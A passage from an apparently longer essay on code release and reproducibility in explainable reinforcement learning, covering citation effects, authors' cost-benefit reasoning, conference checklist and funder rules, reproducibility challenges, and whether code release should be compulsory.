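In this example, the 80 papers with code average 50 citations, and the 120 without average 33. This 50% gap is close to the one in computer graphics, even though releasing code adds no citations here.

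Researchers can remove this kind of bias only if they can measure its source. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019), a study of 500 medical-imaging papers, found that papers using public data had 60.8% more citations a year (95% confidence interval 28.1% to 110.2%). The comparison accounted for open access and code release, but couldn't account for the authors' reputations. The finding is also about public data rather than code, and only 36 of the 500 papers had released code.

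Code release might be a result of popularity as well as a cause of it. In Stodden's survey, 67% of respondents said that the number of requests for their code pushed them towards sharing it, and 71% said the same about a topic receiving a lot of attention. Papers on popular topics also collect more citations whether or not their code is released.

The raw comparison of citations could also understate the benefit of sharing. In computer graphics, 31.3% of papers with industry involvement came with code or a compiled program, compared with 45.4% of purely academic papers. This difference would bias the comparison against sharing if the industry papers also attract more citations because of their resources.

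A fairer comparison would use pairs of papers by the same team, on similar topics and from the same year. Bekkemoen's tables could provide a starting point for XRL. Comparing total citations across the studies in those tables would be misleading, because the share of studies with code rises every year and older papers have had longer to collect citations.

### The author's sum

An author who thinks only about their own career will release code when

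extra citations + reviewers' goodwill > preparation + support + lost lead

where each term is the value the author expects. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) suggests similar motives. Sharing may help a paper get accepted and may bring citations from people who use it as a baseline, but it takes work and may expose faults in the code.

Suppose a PhD student values everything in days of work. All the figures are invented.

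| Term | How the student estimates it | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Extra citations | 5 citations, each worth 1 day | +5 |
| Reviewers' goodwill | 5 percentage points more chance of acceptance, which is worth 40 days | +2 |
| Preparation | Cleaning up and documenting | −6 |
| Support | Answering emails | −3 |
| Lost lead | 10% chance that a rival publishes the follow-up first, at a cost of 30 days | −3 |

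The student would gain 7 days and lose 12 by releasing the code, so the student keeps it private. If ten other teams would each have saved 15 days by not having to reimplement the method, releasing the code would have saved them 150 days, at a net loss to the student of 5. The student doesn't count those 150 days because the other teams would spend them on their own papers. The student would benefit only from the citations, which are already in the table.

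Fairly small changes can reverse the decision. If a conference checklist led reviewers to care more about code, so that releasing it raised the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points, goodwill would be worth 8 days and the gains would total 13 days. The student could also upload the code as it is, with a note that no support is available. If that took one day, the losses would fall to 4 days. Other teams would probably still get most of the benefit, since Gundersen and colleagues found no link between poorly documented code and failed reproductions. *Position* (2026) rejects lack of time to polish as an excuse, because if the software isn't clean, the results may not be either.

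The student also can't be sure how many people will use the code. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) found that, among scientists who write programs, 47% said they published their code most of the time or always, but only 9.5% said that people outside their group reused it that often. If hardly anyone uses the code, the student will get few emails about it but also few citations, and the decision to release it will depend mostly on whether reviewers' goodwill is worth the preparation time.

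Many researchers say they care about the benefit to others. Stodden had expected self-interest to explain both sharing and withholding, but found it mainly in the reasons for withholding. The most common reason for sharing code was to encourage scientific advancement (91%), ahead of publicity (85%). People may exaggerate their good motives in a survey, but the student in the example would release the code even if they valued other teams' time at only slightly more than a thirtieth of their own.

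### How the sum differs in XRL

None of these surveys sampled XRL researchers as a group, so the size of each term in XRL can only be inferred. A survey of the field would need separate questions about each artefact, like those in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which surveyed machine-learning researchers' views on sharing code, training data and trained models.

Preparing and supporting a release is probably a lot of work for small XRL teams. A full release includes the agent, the explainer and the right version of the environment, and one student may be the only person who understands how they fit together. In *AI Research Is Not Magic, It Has to Be Reproducible and Responsible*, Hrckova, Renoux and colleagues (2026) study the problem from the perspective of PhD students in AI and call for better tools to track versions of code and datasets. Such tools would help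 a supervisor rerun a project after the student has left.

A trained agent can be quick to upload, but releasing it may give away more of the researchers' lead, because rivals can start on the next paper at once. The Sokoban case suggests the fear of losing that lead can be excessive. Taufeeque and colleagues released their agent in 2024 and still published a more detailed analysis of it in 2025.

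Any XRL paper with a user study could face limits on data sharing that most machine-learning papers don't. Stodden (2017), in *Reproducibility in Computational Science*, points out that privacy law and ethics board rules place binding restrictions on sharing data about human subjects, and lists restricted access and simulated data among the possible solutions. The questions, instructions and explanations shown to participants contain no personal data, so researchers can usually release them even when the answers have to stay private.

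Raff faced a similar problem with the 2022 citation data. Exact citations by year would have revealed which papers Raff had failed to reproduce, and Raff worried that this might cause junior researchers stress. The released data therefore contains a small amount of random noise, and rerunning the analysis on it gives generally identical results. An XRL team could try the same with participants' ages or response times, though in a study with ten participants even a little noise could change the results.

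Industrial partners can leave researchers with no say in what is released. *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* found that papers written entirely in industry had a low rate of available, working code, and that joint papers with universities had a below-average rate. In XRL, NetEase released recordings from its own game, while DeepMind kept AlphaZero and its Sokoban agent private.

*Position* argues that companies gain little from secrecy that is compatible with good science. Withholding code delays competitors only briefly if the paper contains enough information for others to reimplement the work, and a paper without that information has little scientific value. The Sokoban agent is a possible counterexample. DeepMind's 2019 paper was valuable enough for several teams to build on, but Taufeeque and colleagues did not publish their successful replication until 2024. Some of that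 gap may be due to when they started.

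## Conference, journal and funder rules on code

The PhD student in the invented example kept the code private partly because releasing it would barely have improved the paper's chance of acceptance. Conferences can change that through their rules. NeurIPS, ICML and AISTATS all encourage authors to release code, but none requires it for every paper.

### The NeurIPS checklist

Every NeurIPS submission must include a checklist of 16 questions, which authors answer with "Yes", "No" or "NA" (not applicable) and a short justification. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reprints the guidelines for each question, and they treat reproducibility and code differently.

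One question is whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, with or without code. According to the guidelines, reviewers will look unfavorably on a "No". Another question is whether the paper gives open access to its data and code. A "No" is acceptable here, and reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution. A paper introducing a benchmark like XRL-Bench would therefore have to provide its code, while a paper introducing a saliency method could describe the method in detail instead.

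Authors who don't release their code still have to offer some reasonable way to reproduce the work, such as detailed instructions, a saved model or access to a hosted one. They can restrict access to a closed model, but other researchers should have some way to reproduce or verify the results. A study like DeepMind's on AlphaZero might struggle to meet this requirement, because outsiders can't run the network.

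The checklist covers most of what an XRL paper can release:

| Artefact | What NeurIPS asks authors to provide |
|---|---|
| Training and explainer code | Scripts for all experiments, including the baselines, with the exact command to run (but "No" is acceptable) |
| Trained agents | Nothing specific, though a saved model is one accepted route to reproducibility |
| Environment version | The version of any existing code or dataset that the paper uses |
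| Recorded trajectories | Instructions for getting the raw, intermediate and generated data |
| User-study materials | The full instructions to participants, screenshots if applicable, and details of pay |

The request for baseline scripts is useful because critics of programmatic policies needed the neural baselines more than the programs. If only some experiments can be reproduced, authors should list the ones their scripts omit. A team that released code for Grid-World but not for Seaquest would have to say so.

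In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that a code submission should include training code, evaluation code and dependencies, but the list does not mention trained agents. Small agents would fit within the upload limit of 100 megabytes, which is enough for about 20 copies of the main Sokoban agent.

### How researchers fill it in

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses small decision trees to explain a "shield", a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces a language model's bad answers to the training data behind them. Both teams answered "Yes" on code, with a one-line justification pointing to their supplementary material.

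Answers to the checklist's question about documenting new assets are harder to interpret. The guidelines count code as an asset, but *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* answered "NA" because it introduced no new assets, although it had just reported supplying code. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026), a paper on explaining classifiers, also supplied code in a supplement, but answered "Yes" and described the code's comments and instructions.

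Liu and colleagues answered "Yes" when asked whether they reported error bars or other measures of statistical significance, but wrote only that their results support their claims. They answered "NA" on societal impact, which officially means that the work has none, but then pointed to an appendix that discusses it. These answers don't show that their research is wrong, but anyone counting "Yes" answers across XRL papers to measure code release, as suggested earlier, would also have to read the justifications.

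*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) is a more informative example. It tested whether 14 AI models could stand in for human participants in studies of explanations, and it released its code and the models' saved responses. Its checklist separates repeating the analysis on those responses, which anyone can do, from collecting new ones, which may give different results. Nine of the 14 models were available only through a paid interface, so the saved responses will be especially valuable if the companies change or withdraw those models. XRL papers could similarly distinguish rerunning an explainer on recorded trajectories from training a new agent.

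### ICML, AISTATS and funders

In its 2026 instructions, ICML, another large machine-learning conference, encourages authors to submit code and says that easy availability of code will count in its decisions. NeurIPS tells reviewers in its handbook that answering "No" to some checklist questions is typically not grounds for rejection, but it offers authors no comparable reward for releasing code. The practical difference may be small, because reviewers at both conferences can ignore the supplementary material.

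After accepting a paper, ICML publishes the supplementary files that authors originally submitted, including any code. But authors must remove names and licences from these files to keep the review anonymous. Without a licence, other researchers may be able to read the code but have no clear permission to reuse it. Authors can also submit a text file with a link to an anonymous repository, and the published file may then contain only that link. ICML doesn't accept supplementary files with the final version, so anyone who wants to publish cleaned-up code must host it permanently elsewhere.

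AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, required the manuscript and a copyright form for the final version of a 2026 paper. A link to a code repository was optional.

The NeurIPS rules on code have not become noticeably stricter since 2020. That year, NeurIPS expected, but did not require, code for accepted papers by the final deadline. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS "strongly" encourages releasing code when appropriate. Authors can still leave out commercial simulators and other paid software, as long as they don't contain the algorithm the paper claims as its contribution. NetEase could therefore keep its basketball game private and still release a complete explainer.

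Funders can also impose conditions. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, requires grant holders to give information about any tools that readers need to validate a paper's conclusions. Those tools can include software, but readers would find this information much less useful than the software itself.

NeurIPS requires every accepted paper to list the outside funding that supported it over the previous 36 months. Researchers should be able to use these statements to test whether funders' rules on code matter, by comparing code release under strict and lenient funders while accounting for differences in team size and topic.

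### Did the 2019 policy increase code release?

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, by Joelle Pineau and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that rules increase code release. NeurIPS introduced a policy in 2019 encouraging authors to submit code, and the share of accepted papers with code rose from less than 50% in 2018 to nearly 75% in 2019.

A rise this large in one year is hard to dismiss, but the code policy may not account for all of it. Zhou and colleagues found that code release was already becoming more common at major conferences. NeurIPS also introduced a reproducibility checklist and joined the Reproducibility Challenge in 2019, so the policy's effect can't be separated from theirs. A conference that asks every author for a link will also find code that earlier counts would have missed.

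Definitions of code can also differ. In 2019, ICML chairs Kamalika Chaudhuri and Ruslan Salakhutdinov told authors that detailed pseudocode would count as a code submission. Their guidance appears in *Code submission should be encouraged but not compulsory*, a post on machine-learning researcher John Langford's blog. By that rule, the short procedure in the VIPER paper would have counted as code, although Bekkemoen's table has no tick for the paper.

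Comparing NeurIPS with a similar conference that didn't change its rules would be more convincing. Suppose, as an invented example, that such a conference went from 45% to 60% in the same year. If NeurIPS would have risen by the same 15 percentage points anyway, the new rules would account for about 10 points of its 25-point rise. That assumption might be false if authors who like sharing code moved to the conference that rewarded it.

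XRL had no comparable jump. In Bekkemoen's tables, the share of studies with code rose by only 7 percentage points from 2019 to 2020 and by 4 the year after. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the studies came from many venues and there were only a few dozen per year.

NeurIPS could test whether reminders and technical help lead more authors to release code. It already runs randomised experiments on its review process every year, with approval from an ethics board. It could randomly choose half of the accepted papers whose authors answered "No" on code, send those authors a reminder and an offer of technical help, and count how many papers in each half had public code a year later. This would not measure the effect of a compulsory rule.

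### Does anyone check the answers?

A "Yes" on the NeurIPS checklist at submission doesn't establish that code is public, because reviewers must keep submitted code confidential and use it only for reviewing. After acceptance, authors should provide a non-anonymous link to the code. Confirming that code is public therefore requires checking the published paper as well as the checklist.

A full check would have several stages, and papers could drop out at each one. In an invented example, 80% of papers have a "Yes", 90% of those have a working link, 70% of the working links lead to code that runs, and 60% of the programs that run reproduce the main results. The conference could truthfully report that 80% of its papers promised code, even though outsiders could use that code to reproduce the main results of only about 30% of all papers (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6).

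The NeurIPS code of ethics calls for enough information to reproduce the results, and NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication for violations. But the conference handbook doesn't assign anyone to run a paper's code. It describes the checklist as a way to help authors reflect, and reviewers can use it if they wish.

NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers. Searching the reviews of XRL papers for comments on the code would give a minimum estimate of how often reviewers look at it, since some probably open the files without mentioning it.

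AI agents might reduce the work of checking whether papers can be reproduced. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has invited people to use agents to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. According to its *Instructions & Tutorial for Authors*, every attempt produces a public logbook, which is judged and ranked on a leaderboard. The accompanying list of papers has separate columns for code, models and data. The models column could fill a gap in Bekkemoen's tables, which have no column for trained agents.

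Failed attempts would be as hard to interpret as failed reimplementations by people. Participants who want a high rank may also avoid papers that need a lot of computation, which would leave out methods that retrain many agents.

### A place to publish repeated studies

Researchers have little reason to repeat someone else's work if they can't publish the result. Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) at the ICLR conference in 2018 to invite researchers to reproduce published results and share their findings. After eight editions, the challenge became an official NeurIPS track in 2026, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announcement.

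The Challenge leaves most of the reviewing to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that accepts papers throughout the year. TMLR asks its reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, and doesn't require a new method. These criteria suit studies that repeat earlier work, which other journals might reject as unoriginal. For the 2026 track, NeurIPS (2026) accepts reproducibility papers that were submitted to TMLR between 20 June 2025 and 30 September 2026 and accepted with no more than minor revisions.

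In their call for the *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2025*, the organisers asked for novel research, including results that go beyond the original paper, so a plain rerun may still not be enough. The two repetitions of the trajectory-attribution study would fit, since one team added another Atari game and the other expanded the human study. The organisers also invited studies of several related papers and analyses of reproducibility in a particular subfield. A team that checked which links in the 187 rows of Bekkemoen's tables still work could have submitted the result.

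If a team reruns a saliency method and gets exactly the published maps, the requirement for something new might mean it has to add experiments before anyone would publish the finding, even though other researchers would benefit from knowing. Surprising results are easier to extend into a full paper, so the published repetitions could make XRL look less reproducible than it is.

The new track may also not last, as NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes it as an experiment. Authors can present their papers only at the Sydney site, and attending may be too expensive for students elsewhere. The main conference has a category for negative results, but according to the handbook, authors should expect a high bar.

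### Should release be compulsory?

Langford, who has worked at Microsoft Research, argues against making code compulsory, mainly because reproducibility is valuable but not the only thing that matters. He considers AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, worth publishing even though few people could repeat the work, because it showed what was possible. He also distinguishes between papers about algorithms, theory and applications. Code for a theory paper may waste everyone's time, and an application may depend on private data or an enormous amount of computation.

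The AlphaGo Zero example is less persuasive for XRL. A Go program's wins show its strength, and anyone can inspect its moves, but testing an explanation of why it chose those moves requires access to the network, as it did for Leela and the Sokoban agents. Readers therefore have to take more on trust when a company publishes an explanation of a private agent than when it publishes the agent's playing record.

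Langford compares a rule making code compulsory to ignoring every medical study whose data aren't fully public. That would remove the evidence for most health policy, since patient data are usually private. But medicines regulators can examine trial data that the public never sees, and conferences could similarly ask for code in confidence. NeurIPS already promises authors confidentiality. However, reviewers may work for a competitor, and a company has to trust them to keep its code confidential.

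Fairness to industry is a concern, but companies differ in what they can release. Kenny and Amoukou work at JP Morgan, and their team published its code and raw data, leaving third-party material under its original terms. A rule that let authors withhold specific components if they gave reasons would exclude fewer companies than one that required full release. But it could be abused, because outsiders often can't tell whether a commercial reason is genuine.

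If code release were compulsory, small groups would have to prepare their releases with little help, but they would also gain the most from other people's trained agents and baselines. A rule that accepted untidy code and did not require them to support it would reduce the work.

The strongest practical objection is reviewers' workload. ICML aims for three reviews of each paper. If a conference received 10,000 submissions and each review included two hours of running code, the total would be 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work. Two hours would also be far too short for the trajectory method, which trains about ten extra agents for each environment. Langford suggests treating code like an appendix, which reviewers can open if they want to.

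Conferences can require authors to release code without making every reviewer run it. A conference could ask for the files at acceptance and have paid staff test a random sample. At eight hours per paper, testing 100 papers would take one person about five months. Any author who answered "Yes" would then face some chance of a check. For XRL papers, the staff could start by loading the trained agent, running the explainer on one recorded state and comparing the output with the explanation printed in the paper.
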